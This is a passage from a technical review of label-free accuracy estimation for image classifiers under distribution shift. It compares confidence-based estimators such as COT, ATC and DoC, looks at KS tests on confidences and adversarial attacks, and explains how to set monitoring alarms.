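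**Confidence optimal transport (COT)** uses all the softmax outputs, not only the largest. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, start from the observation that a failing classifier often predicts some classes too frequently. If a classifier labels every photograph a cat and only half of them show cats, at least half of its predictions are wrong, however confident it is. COT therefore assigns a class to each new input in such a way that the classes appear in the same proportions as in the training data. Among all such assignments it chooses the one that agrees best with the softmax outputs:

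estimated error = smallest possible average of (1 − softmax output for the assigned class)

Suppose a classifier labels four photographs as cats with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and half of the training images were dogs. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 0.20. COT has to assign two of the photographs to "dog", and assigning the last two gives the smallest total mismatch with the classifier's probabilities. The mismatches are then 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the estimated error is their average, 0.40. If two of the four really are dogs, the true error is 0.50.

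Average confidence amounts to the same calculation with each input assigned to its predicted class. That assignment always gives the lowest possible error estimate, so COT's estimate is never lower than the one from average confidence. COT assumes that the true class proportions have not changed. In an audit with label-preserving perturbations, they cannot change. The examiner still needs to know the proportions, but if clean accuracy is high, the shares of the predicted classes on clean inputs are a reasonable substitute. The assumption is riskier in monitoring, because the mix of incoming cases can vary with the season or the customer.

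Lu and colleagues also describe a variant, COTT, which takes the share of inputs whose cost exceeds a threshold instead of averaging the costs. This makes the estimate less sensitive to a few extreme costs. They set the threshold as in ATC, so that the share matches the error rate on labelled validation data. The time needed to find the best assignment grows with the cube of the number of inputs, so Lu and colleagues split large sets into batches of at most 10,000, each of which takes about ten seconds.

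### Why every estimator needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Even with complete knowledge of the labelled reference distribution and the new unlabelled inputs, estimating accuracy requires an assumption that fixes how labels depend on those inputs.

For example, a two-class classifier might flag 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If half of the reference patients are ill, it flags 35% of all reference patients and its accuracy is 75%. Later it flags 55% of patients. Illness may have become more common while the classifier still flags the same shares of ill and healthy patients. In that case, 90% of patients are now ill and accuracy has fallen to 63%. Alternatively, the probability of illness may be unchanged among flagged patients and among unflagged ones, in which case accuracy has risen to 78%.

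If the classifier gives one confidence to all flagged patients and another to all unflagged ones, the confidences on the new patients are the same under both explanations, and so is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D. If the classifier was calibrated on the reference patients, its average confidence would give an accuracy estimate of 78%. This estimate is correct under the second explanation but 15 percentage points too high under the first.

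Statisticians call the first case label shift and the second covariate shift. Real changes may fit neither. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most work on label-free performance estimation makes strong assumptions about where a change originates, and considers settings in which the population changes and data quality deteriorates at the same time.

### How accurate the estimates are

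Accuracy estimates are usually judged by mean absolute error, the average distance between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. In the original DoC experiments, on twelve ImageNet networks and six natural shifts such as video frames and sketches, average confidence had an error of 9.2 points. DoC reduced it to 7.2 without regression and 5.0 with regression. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an error of 23 points. The methods failed on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen to mislead ImageNet classifiers, where average confidence had an error of 47.6 points and DoC with regression had an error of 38.9.

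Later comparisons cover more methods and different data. The table shows results from Lu and colleagues alongside those from a newer benchmark in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026). All figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Estimator | CIFAR-10 with corruptions, 2023 | New kinds of object, 2023 | Three imbalanced tasks, 2026 |
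|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 9.1 | 31.4 | 7.3 |
| DoC | 8.5 | 30.5 | 10.4 |
| ATC | 4.2 | 19.9 | 4.4 |
| COT | 2.2 | 17.8 | not tested |
| COTT | 1.7 | 10.5 | not tested |

The second column of results comes from Nonliving-26, a dataset whose test images show kinds of object missing from the training images of the same class. With animals, this would be like training the class "dog" on golden retrievers and testing it on huskies. On some Nonliving-26 test sets, ATC estimated an error rate of about 10% when the true rate was close to 100%.

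The 2026 benchmark covers 197 shifts. Most are corruptions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, and the rest are seven collections of skin-lesion photographs from other institutions. The classifiers were trained on many more images of some classes than of others, which is common in medicine. Such classifiers tend to be over-confident when they predict a common class and under-confident when they predict a rare one, so a single correction for all classes fits neither. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues gave each predicted class its own threshold or temperature. This lowered the error of ATC from 4.4 to 3.5 points, and the error of ATC with temperature scaling from 4.5 to 2.9. In a harder test with images from only the two rarest classes, the error fell by more, from 27.0 to 21.7 points, but was still high.

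DoC did worse than average confidence in this benchmark but slightly better in the older ones, probably because of the calibration. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues chose the temperature that made mean confidence equal to accuracy on the validation data. At that temperature, DoC would give the same estimate as average confidence, because the reference over-confidence would be zero. Their DoC instead subtracted a constant from the unscaled confidences, so the 3-point difference comes from the choice between rescaling the logits and subtracting a constant.

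A second benchmark from 2026 suggests that progress since COTT has been slow. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that all these estimators share the weakness of relying on the outputs of the model whose reliability is in doubt. Their method, FRAP, blends that model's softmax outputs with those of CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and their captions, giving more weight to the more confident of the two. It then measures how well the tested classifier agrees with the blend. Across ten groups of datasets, FRAP had an average error of 6.5 points, against 6.7 for COTT. The error was 7.3 points when SigLIP, another general-purpose model of this kind, replaced CLIP.

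The idea behind COT has also worked outside photography. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with a transport estimator that likewise uses the class proportions of the training data. The transport estimator was less sensitive to a growing mismatch between predicted and true class proportions, and most of its errors stayed below 10 points. Relying on the training proportions becomes a weakness when the true proportions change. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments with such a change, Lu and colleagues measured an error of 4.7 points for COTT and 1.5 for average confidence.

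Average errors of 3 to 7 points are small enough to distinguish a mild loss of accuracy from a collapse in most of the conditions tested, but too large to show whether accuracy has fallen by 2 points. Errors are much larger in the worst cases, where the classifier is wrong with high confidence and every estimator based on its confidences greatly overestimates accuracy.

### Volatility in Certainty

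Hemmati and colleagues take a different approach. Their Volatility in Certainty (VC) gives no estimate in accuracy points, but they propose it as a label-free stand-in for accuracy because the two are strongly correlated. For each input i, they compute the margin δ_i, which is the largest softmax output minus the second largest. They sort the N margins from lowest to highest and average the squared log-ratios of neighbouring values over the middle 60% of the list:

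VC = average of [log(δ_(k+1) / (δ_k + 0.000001))]², for k from 0.2N to 0.8N

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. VC increases as the margins spread out. Without trimming, margins of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96 give an average of about 0.0005, and margins of 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 give about 0.15.

Multiplying all the margins by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged, so if an attack halved every margin in the first example, VC would stay almost the same, even though the KS distance between the old and new margins would be 1. VC also depends on the number of inputs, since a larger sample has smaller gaps between neighbours. For a smooth distribution, doubling the sample cuts VC to roughly a quarter, so VC values are comparable only between sets of equal size.

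Hemmati and colleagues tested a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST, and a larger convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In one experiment they took sets of 1,000 images and replaced a growing share, from none to all, with images altered by the fast gradient sign method at a strength of 0.10. In the other they attacked all 10,000 test images and raised the strength from 0 to 0.030 in steps of 0.002. The table shows the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of VC:

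| Network | Growing share of attacked images | Growing strength of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | −0.94 | −0.952 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | −0.94 | −0.994 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | −0.89 | −0.850 |

These correlations look impressive, but the first experiment would produce a strong correlation for almost any quantity that responds to the attack. When a share β of the images comes from the attack, the expected accuracy is

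(1 − β) · clean accuracy + β · accuracy under attack

which is a straight line in β. Mean confidence follows a straight line too, and the true D between the mixture and the clean distribution is β times its value for a fully attacked set. If the attack changes the confidences at all, D therefore has a correlation of −1 with accuracy, apart from sampling noise. Hemmati and colleagues did not compare VC with D or with mean confidence, so their results give no reason to prefer it to either.

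A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss. An attack that lowers accuracy by 1 point at full share and one that lowers it by 90 points can both give a correlation near −1. Converting VC or D into accuracy requires the slope of the line, which depends on the attack and the model. The second experiment has the same limitation, because it varies only the strength of a single attack.

Other experiments confirm that a relation fitted to one family of changes may not hold for another. Guillory and colleagues also tested the Fréchet distance, which compares a network's internal features on two datasets. A regression on this distance, trained on some synthetic corruptions, predicted accuracy under others with an error of 3.9 points, as good as DoC. On natural shifts, it did worse than using the average confidence as the estimate. Garg and colleagues fitted a line relating DoC's estimates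 to true accuracy on familiar kinds of animal. On new kinds, the fitted estimates were still off by 13.3 points on average, compared with 10.2 for ATC without such a fit.

The correlation between VC and accuracy weakened when something other than the attack varied. Hemmati and colleagues followed a network through its training on clean images and found a correlation of −0.878 while accuracy was above 50%, but only −0.132 while it was below. Stronger attacks could also weaken it. The fast gradient sign method changes the image in a single step, but Kalita and Singh found that attacks that take many steps can leave a network more confident than before. A more demanding test would fit the relation between VC and accuracy on some perturbations, use it to predict accuracy on others, and compare the errors, in accuracy points, with those of D, mean confidence and ATC.

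## When confidence and accuracy move apart

Accuracy loss equals the fall in mean confidence plus the rise in over-confidence, so the confidences are a good guide to lost accuracy only while over-confidence stays about the same. If over-confidence changes, a classifier's confidences can shift a lot even though it makes no more mistakes than before. Its accuracy can also fall sharply while its confidences stay nearly the same.

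### Shifts without accuracy loss

A change in the mix of classes can shift the confidences by itself. Suppose a classifier sorts inputs into classes A and B and is right on 90% of each, but is less confident about A. The KS distance between its confidences on the two classes is 0.4, and their cumulative distributions are furthest apart at a confidence of 0.9. The share of inputs belonging to A then rises from 50% to 80%.

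| Inputs | Confidence at or below 0.9 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 60% | 90% |
| Class B | 20% | 90% |
| Old mix, 50% A | 40% | 90% |
| New mix, 80% A | 52% | 90% |

At every confidence t, the gap between the new and old curves is

F_new(t) − F_old(t) = (0.8 − 0.5) · [F_A(t) − F_B(t)]

D is therefore 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, although accuracy has not changed. KS(conf)'s 1% threshold for a batch of 1,000 is 0.051, so nearly every batch of that size would set off the alarm. D could also be 0.12 if accuracy differed between A and B. If the classifier were right on 85% of A and 95% of B, the same change in the mix would lower accuracy by three points, and if those two figures were reversed, it would raise accuracy by three points.

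Testing each predicted class separately reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the old mix, 90% of the inputs labelled A are truly A, compared with 97% in the new mix. If the misclassified Bs tend to have lower confidence than the true As, the confidences of the inputs labelled A rise slightly. An audit avoids the problem because the clean and perturbed sets contain the same inputs.

Confidence can also fall on every input while all the predictions stay the same. Suppose dirt on a camera lens halves every pixel value, and the classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixels, with no constant term. This halves every logit, as temperature scaling with T = 2 would, so the predictions and accuracy don't change. With two classes and clean logit gaps between 3 and 5, the confidences fall from a range of 0.95 to 0.99 to a range of 0.82 to 0.92. The two ranges don't overlap,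 so D is 1, the largest possible value. Most networks have constant terms, so their logits don't scale exactly with the pixels, but dimming or fading can still shrink the logits more than it reorders them.

Kalita and Singh measured how under-confident a usable classifier can be. They trained two versions of the final layer of the same CIFAR-10 network. The fully trained version was right on 92.1% of images, with a mean confidence of 0.963. The version they stopped after 50 training steps was right on 79.3%, with a mean confidence of 0.255. If someone deployed the second version instead of the first by mistake, confidence would fall by 0.71 and accuracy by 0.13.

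The under-trained version's confidences hardly changed when Kalita and Singh perturbed the images, but this does not guarantee a small D. If nearly all the confidences lie in a narrow band around 0.255, a shift of 0.01 may be enough to separate those for clean images from those for perturbed images.

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* that researchers have paid much less attention to under-confidence than to over-confidence. They propose an "inverse" attack that reveals where a model is under-confident, and add the resulting examples to its training data to improve calibration.

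### Accuracy loss with little or no shift

The opposite failure occurs when a classifier is as confident in its wrong predictions as in its right ones. Suppose a perturbation lowers accuracy from a to a′ but changes neither the distribution of confidence among right predictions, F_right, nor the distribution among wrong ones, F_wrong. Then

F_pert(t) − F_clean(t) = (a − a′) · [F_wrong(t) − F_right(t)]

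so D equals the accuracy loss multiplied by the KS distance between wrong and right predictions. If that distance is 0.6, an accuracy loss of 0.30 gives a D of 0.18, which is easy to detect. If it is 0.1, the same loss gives a D of 0.03, below the 5% threshold of 0.061 for an audit with 1,000 inputs on each side. If it is zero, D is zero however many predictions are wrong.

Perturbations can also make incorrect predictions harder to tell from correct ones by their confidence. For four CIFAR-10 networks, Kalita and Singh found that a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than an incorrect one 88% of the time on clean images, but 82% on corrupted images.

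The true D is also zero when only the definition of the correct label changes, as in the earlier example of a bank that redefines fraud.

Some perturbations change the class of the input. If every image in a set with equal numbers of 0s, 1s, 6s, 8s and 9s is turned upside down, the 0s, 1s and 8s look much the same, but the 6s look like 9s and the 9s look like 6s. A classifier that reads every digit as it now appears may have almost the same distribution of confidences as before. An evaluator who kept the original labels, which are now wrong for the 6s and 9s, would measure 60% accuracy and mistakenly conclude that the confidence test had missed a large loss of accuracy.

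If the same digits come from handwritten forms read by a scanner mounted upside down, the old labels are still correct, because the writer meant a 6, and the accuracy loss is real. The images and confidences are the same in both situations, so no test on them can distinguish a harmless change of class from a serious fault.

### What unlabelled data cannot determine

These failures all occur because unlabelled data do not determine r(x), the probability that the classifier's prediction for input x is correct. Accuracy is the average of r(x) over all inputs. Unlabelled data provide only the inputs and, because the classifier is a fixed function, its confidence on each one.

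The medical classifier in the earlier example could have had an accuracy of 63% or 78% with the same confidences. Without any assumption, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the inputs, the confidences and D would be the same whether every prediction was right or every prediction was wrong.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result for prediction sets, which are lists of plausible classes that a classifier gives instead of a single answer. Given labelled data from the old conditions and unlimited unlabelled inputs from the new ones, they construct two possible relations between the new inputs and their labels. Both fit all the data but require different cut-offs for deciding which classes to list. Any method that uses no new labels must behave identically in both cases,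 so if it makes the sets large enough for one case, they are larger than necessary in the other.

An additional assumption about how the old and new conditions are related can make it possible to estimate accuracy without labels. Han, Qu and colleagues name three such assumptions: covariate shift, label shift, and a limit on how much the joint distribution of inputs and labels can change.

Under covariate shift, r(x) stays the same for each input, and only how often each input appears changes. If the new inputs resemble ones in the labelled reference data, an examiner can estimate accuracy by giving more weight to the reference inputs that have become more common. The examiner needs the inputs themselves for this, because the confidences may not contain enough information. Suppose a classifier gives every photograph a confidence of 0.8, and is right on 90% of daytime photographs and 70% of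 night-time ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 80% and it is calibrated. If only night-time photographs arrive, accuracy falls to 70% but D is zero, even though an examiner who looked at the photographs would notice the change.

Under label shift, only the proportions of the classes change, so the classifier is still right on the same share of each class, and

accuracy = sum over classes of (new share of the class) · (old accuracy on the class)

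The examiner can estimate each class's new share of the data without labels from how often the classifier now predicts it, if the classifier's predictions distinguish the classes well enough.

Kalita and Singh tried to correct for this kind of shift in the retinal scans of OCTMNIST. Drusen, small deposits under the retina, account for 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong predictions on them were as stable under mild perturbations as its other predictions. Adjusting the logits for the true class proportions raised the average recognition rate over 33 runs from 14% to 53%. This correction also narrowed the gap between the stability of the predictions and their accuracy by 0.102, but by only 0.040 when Kalita and Singh estimated the proportions from unlabelled images.

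A limit on how much the joint distribution of inputs and labels has changed puts an upper bound on the error rate, but doesn't give an estimate of it. If no combination of input and label has become more than twice as common, the error rate can at most double, so a classifier that was right on 95% of inputs must still be right on at least 90%.

Unlabelled data can sometimes refute the assumption of label shift, because that assumption requires the new inputs to be a mixture of the old classes in different proportions. Covariate shift allows any distribution of inputs, so unlabelled data can never refute it. An operator who relies on covariate shift needs some other reason to believe the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged, such as knowing that the only change was a new camera and that the new images still contain enough detail to identify the classes.

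Instead of making an assumption, one can label a small sample from the new conditions. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses such a sample to train a second model that predicts where the original classifier will fail. In effect, the second model estimates r(x). It can use the top-class confidence as an input, but it learns from the labels how reliable that confidence is under the new conditions. Zhou and colleagues prefer to predict failures directly because a detected shift may not affect performance.

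### Corrupted images

Kalita and Singh measured how well confidence works on clean, corrupted and attacked images. They did not compute KS distances, but many of their results are relevant to the KS comparison.

They mainly asked whether a prediction's stability gives any information about its correctness that its confidence does not. For each image, they calculated a consistency score, which is the average of two numbers: the share of the six mild perturbations that leave the predicted class unchanged, and one minus the average change in top-class confidence. They ran 201 evaluations with three random seeds. The classifiers included convolutional networks and vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet and given a new final layer, as well as 14 public networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10.

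On clean images, confidence was the better guide to errors. For the pretrained convolutional networks, it had an AUROC of 0.876 for separating right from wrong predictions, compared with 0.819 for the consistency score, which also took 8 to 15 times as much computation. A simple inequality helps to explain this. Let the margin be the gap between the two largest logits, and let Δ be the vector of changes that a perturbation makes to the logits. The predicted class can change only if

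margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the vector. The margin is already available from the clean image. Among images with similar margins, the size of the logit change separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515, barely better than chance. Perturbing the images therefore added almost no information about which predictions were correct.

Mean confidence was a much less reliable estimate of accuracy under noise. Kalita and Singh ran the 14 CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a standard collection that applies 19 corruptions to the test images at five severities. Under the four noise corruptions (Gaussian, shot, speckle and impulse), over-confidence averaged 0.38, meaning that mean confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points. If over-confidence on clean images was about 0.04, as it was for the fully trained final layer described above, accuracy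 fell by about 34 points more than mean confidence did.

Results were much better in a second experiment, in which Kalita and Singh applied six corruptions of their own at five severities and tested four of the pretrained convolutional networks. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimated accuracy with a mean absolute error of 4.9 points, compared with 9.1 points for average confidence. Replacing confidence with the consistency score in ATC raised the error to 12.4 points. The networks and corruptions differed from those in the CIFAR-10-C experiment, so the errors of 4.9 and 9.1 points do not show that either estimator would work under the noise that produced an over-confidence of 0.38. These four networks were also unusually well calibrated on clean images, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of less than 2 points.

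The consistency score was useful where over-confidence was greatest. Under the noise corruptions, its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. A score based only on blurring the image did even better, with an AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, so if a prediction changes after blurring, the noise probably caused the original prediction.

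However, the improvement depended on having labelled examples of similar corruptions. Kalita and Singh trained a simple model to predict from confidence and the consistency measures which classifications were correct. Adding consistency raised the AUROC under noise by 0.13 when the model was trained on labelled examples of the same corruption. The gain fell to 0.067 when the model was trained on every corruption except the one being tested, which still included other kinds of noise, and to 0.002 when it was trained on every family of corruption except noise. An operator who meets an unfamiliar corruption therefore cannot rely on a consistency score to correct for over-confidence.

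Kalita and Singh also tested an alarm for shifted data, setting its threshold on some corruptions and trying it on others. With top-class confidence, the alarm reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of unshifted cases that correctly raise no alarm. The margin reached 0.91 and the consistency score 0.72. This is good evidence that a confidence threshold can work on corruptions it wasn't tuned on. But a balanced accuracy of 0.94 could mean 94% detection with a 6% false-alarm rate, or 89% detection with a 1% false-alarm rate, which would give an operator very different workloads. Balanced accuracy also measures only how well the alarm detects shifts, and an alarm can detect them even when confidence falls much less than accuracy.

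### Attacks that raise confidence

Noise inflates confidence by accident, but an adversarial attack can make a classifier more confident in a wrong class than it was in the right one. Kalita and Singh used projected gradient descent, which changes an image in many small steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's error, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. They attacked 500 test images in each of 42 runs on the 14 CIFAR-10 networks. For comparison, they also gave the networks images from SVHN, which shows house numbers, and CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from CIFAR-10's.

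An AUROC below 0.5 means that the changed images tend to have higher confidences than the clean ones. The earlier argument that limits the AUROC by the total variation distance also works with a directional distance, because a cut-off on confidence can never separate two samples by more than the gap between their cumulative curves. If U is the upward distance, then

1 − AUROC ≤ 1/2 + U − U²/2

Rearranging gives

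U ≥ 1 − √(2 · AUROC)

For inputs that lower confidence, replacing AUROC with 1 − AUROC in the same formula gives a lower bound on the downward distance. D is at least as large as either distance.

| Changed images | AUROC of confidence | Direction of shift | D is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, pixel limit 2/255 | 0.370 | Up | 0.14 |
| Attack, pixel limit 4/255 | 0.105 | Up | 0.54 |
| Attack, pixel limit 8/255 | 0.023 | Up | 0.79 |
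| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.890 | Down | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.853 | Down | 0.46 |

The AUROCs are averages over 42 runs, so the limits apply to the average D. They hold because each limit is a convex function of the AUROC, so averaging the limits for the separate runs would give at least the values in the table.

Even the weakest attack is detectable with 500 clean and 500 attacked images, since the 0.14 in the first row exceeds the two-sample 1% threshold of 0.103. An alarm triggered only by a fall in confidence would miss all three attacks, as would the one-sided version of KS(conf) that Sun and Lampert suggest developing, if it tested only for lower confidence. Under the stronger attacks, an estimator such as average confidence would also indicate that the classifier had improved. In a separate test on four of the networks, an attack with twice as many steps changed 98% of the predictions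 at a pixel limit of 4/255 and all of them at 8/255.

The limits for the attack at 4/255 and for the house numbers are almost the same, and nearly every prediction is wrong in both cases, but one raises confidence and the other lowers it. An operator who records only D would lose the direction of the shift, which best distinguishes the two.

These distances assume that every image in the batch has been altered. If an attacker can alter only a tenth of the images, the limits for the three attacks shrink to 0.014, 0.054 and 0.079. KS(conf)'s threshold for a batch of 1,000 is 0.051, so the weakest attack could easily go undetected and the middle one might be detected only about half the time.

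On single images, the consistency score performed better than confidence, with AUROCs of 0.829, 0.800 and 0.726 for the three attacks. Mild perturbations partly undo an attack, so the predictions for attacked images are less stable. Kalita and Singh then tested an attack designed to also keep the predictions stable. At 4/255, its strongest version reduced the AUROC of the consistency score to 0.09 but changed only 6% of the predictions. They tested only one attack of this kind and do not claim that better attacks would face the same trade-off.

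An attacker who knows about a confidence test can also manipulate the confidences to match the reference sample. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes attacks on graph neural networks that raise or lower confidence, although lowering it worked less reliably.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data so that a network learns to classify them correctly. It also changes the network's confidence. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same design. It defines over-confidence as the mean confidence on wrong predictions. This measure does not depend on the number of errors, so it differs from mean confidence minus accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks were highly over-confident and the adversarially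 trained ones much less so, even on clean images. When attacked with projected gradient descent, the ordinary networks were more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones.

Grabinski and colleagues also report an average calibration error of 0.67 for the ordinary networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, against 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones. These figures are hard to interpret. Calibration error normally means the average gap between confidence and the accuracy at that confidence, and it cannot exceed the sum of the error rate and 1 minus the mean confidence. For a network that is right on 90% of images with a mean confidence of 0.95, the maximum is 0.15. A value of 0.67 must measure something else or come from networks that are far less accurate or less confident than ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. The comparison of confidence on wrong predictions is more reliable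 evidence.

Lower confidence on errors should make a confidence test more sensitive, because D grows with the distance between the confidences of right and wrong predictions. But this may not hold for unfamiliar attacks. Grabinski and colleagues also used an attack called Squares, which randomly changes an image, within a fixed limit, until the prediction changes. Under this attack, mean confidence hardly moved in the adversarially trained networks but fluctuated heavily in the ordinary ones. When they tried to detect wrong predictions from confidence under unfamiliar attacks, the adversarially trained networks did about as badly as the ordinary ones. A small D for an adversarially trained network is therefore weak evidence that it has withstood an attack unlike those in its training.

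The same caution applies to comparisons between networks. If D is 0.05 for one network and 0.15 for another, the first may have lost less accuracy, or its confidence when it is wrong may be closer to its confidence when it is right.

### Confidence and the stability of single predictions

In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) tested whether high confidence on the clean input is a sign that a prediction is robust, which would make the perturbations unnecessary. They define the average-case robustness of an input as the probability that its predicted class stays the same under random noise.

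For a linear classifier with two classes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, this probability is

Φ(margin / (σ · ‖g‖))

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution and ‖g‖ measures how quickly the margin changes as the pixels change. The softmax confidence depends on the margin but not on ‖g‖. With a margin of 4, the confidence is 0.98. If σ · ‖g‖ is 2, the prediction survives the noise 98% of the time. If it is 8, it survives only 69% of the time. A linear classifier has the same ‖g‖ everywhere, but in a deep network ‖g‖ varies from one input to another, so two images with the same confidence can differ in robustness.

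Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju compared confidence with average-case robustness in residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two were not strongly correlated in ordinarily trained networks. Training that makes a network less sensitive to small input changes strengthened the relationship, but the researchers still describe it as mild.

A second experiment gives weaker support. A small network learned to distinguish the CIFAR-10 images with the highest robustness from those with the lowest, and it was right on 92% of its test images. A similar network trained to distinguish images with the highest and lowest softmax confidence was right on 58%. Each test set contained only 50 images. On CIFAR-100, with 500 test images, the figures were 74% and 55%. The experiment shows that robust and vulnerable images look different. For instance, robust ones often have brighter colours and stronger contrast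 with the background. It does not directly test how well confidence predicts robustness.

Kalita and Singh found a somewhat clearer relation with their milder perturbations. Across their pretrained networks, the rank correlation between the margin and the share of perturbations that left the prediction unchanged averaged 0.55, ranging from 0.40 to 0.68. Predictions with large margins tend to be more stable, but there are many exceptions.

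A large enough margin can nevertheless support a guarantee, and the cut-off can be set without labels. Kalita and Singh applied all six perturbations to each of 1,000 unlabelled images and recorded the largest value of √2 · ‖Δ‖ for each image. They set the cut-off at approximately the 95th percentile of these values and certify a new image if its clean margin exceeds the cut-off. If new images come from the same distribution as the 1,000, the probability that an image is certified and still changes class under at least one of the perturbations is at most 5%. The highest rate observed in 84 runs was 0.3%.

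On average, only 23% of images received a certificate, and for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 the share was 1.2%. When Kalita and Singh applied the clean cut-off to corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the share fell to between 0.02% and 0.8%. Certified predictions were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest. However, the certificate guarantees only that the predicted class will not change, so a prediction that was wrong on the clean image can still be certified.

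## How to set an alarm and what to check alongside it

Most operators need an alarm that goes off when the classifier has lost more accuracy than they can accept. A KS test's p-value is not enough for this, because it only indicates whether D is larger than chance would explain. The alarm level has to be set using labelled data on which the examiner can measure both D and the accuracy loss.

### Choosing a D that matters

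To set an alarm, an operator first decides how much error to tolerate. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) call a shift harmful if it raises the error rate by more than a preset amount, and benign otherwise. The operator can instead set an absolute limit, such as a minimum accuracy of 80%.

The examiner then applies many perturbations at several severities to labelled validation data, and records D and the accuracy loss for each. People can't reliably guess the loss from how the images look. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a small network on digits altered by motion blur, a zigzag line or a shift in position. Only the shift was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest change to the human eye.

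Suppose the measurements are as follows and the tolerated loss is 0.05:

| Perturbation | D | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mild blur | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Strong blur | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Mild darkening | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Strong darkening | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Mild noise | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Strong noise | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Strong blur and strong noise exceed the tolerance, and 0.09 is the highest alarm level that catches both. Any level that catches the noise also flags strong darkening, even though the loss from darkening is acceptable.

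The examiner should test the alarm level on whole families of perturbation that were not used to choose it. Without the noise results, the same rule would have set the level at 0.22, and strong noise would have lowered accuracy by 15 points without triggering an alarm. Leaving out single severities is too easy a test, because the remaining severities of the same perturbation show roughly what to expect. Results from one family may not hold for another. Kalita and Singh found that their consistency scores helped under noise, but that this benefit did not carry over to families of corruption left out of training. If no level works across families, the operator should treat D only as a prompt to collect labels.

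The alarm level also has to allow for sampling error. If the true D is 0.09, the two cumulative confidence distributions differ by 0.09 at some confidence t. In a batch of 1,000, the observed gap at t has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√1000, or 0.016, and the batch's D is at least as large as this gap. An alarm level 1.645 standard deviations below 0.09, at 0.064, therefore catches at least about 95% of such batches. This is still above 0.051, KS(conf)'s 1% threshold for chance differences. For batches of 500, the same calculation gives an alarm level of 0.053, which is below the chance threshold of 0.073, so the operator would have to accept more misses or more false alarms, or wait for larger batches.

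Upward and downward distances may need separate alarm levels. Attacks can raise confidence while sharply reducing accuracy, so a small upward distance may warrant an alarm even when a downward distance of the same size does not.

### After an alarm

A quick first step is to rerun some stored reference inputs through the deployed system. If their confidences differ from the recorded ones, the model or its preprocessing has changed, and the new inputs may be fine.

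If the stored inputs give the same confidences as before, the operator should look at the direction of the shift. A downward shift suggests blur, poor lighting or unfamiliar objects. An upward shift can come from an attack, from saturated pixels or from a run of unusually easy cases. When both distances are large, some inputs have probably become easier and others harder.

The predicted classes help narrow down the cause of an alarm. If "cat" made up 30% of the reference predictions and makes up 45% of a batch of 1,000, the 15-point rise is about ten times the standard error of 1.4 points. With many classes, the operator should combine the rare ones before running a chi-squared test.

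The next step is to repeat the KS test within each predicted class. These tests are much less sensitive. If the batch of 1,000 divides equally into ten classes, each test has 100 inputs, and with a Bonferroni correction the 5% threshold is 0.17, compared with 0.043 for the whole batch. The two checks together suggest where to look:

| Predicted-class shares | Confidences within classes | Likely explanation |
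|---|---|---|
| Changed | Steady | A different mix of cases |
| Steady | Lower in most classes | A general fault, such as blur or dim light |
| Steady | Changed in one class | A new kind of object in that class |
| One class much more common | Changed in that class | Unfamiliar or damaged inputs that the model assigns to one class |

None of these patterns is proof, so somebody should look at the inputs. KS(conf)'s fullest-bin method can select examples to inspect, and these can be compared with a random selection from the reference period. Once the operator has identified the fault, such as condensation on the lens, an examiner can simulate it on stored labelled images and measure the accuracy loss directly.

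### Bounding the accuracy loss with the flip rate

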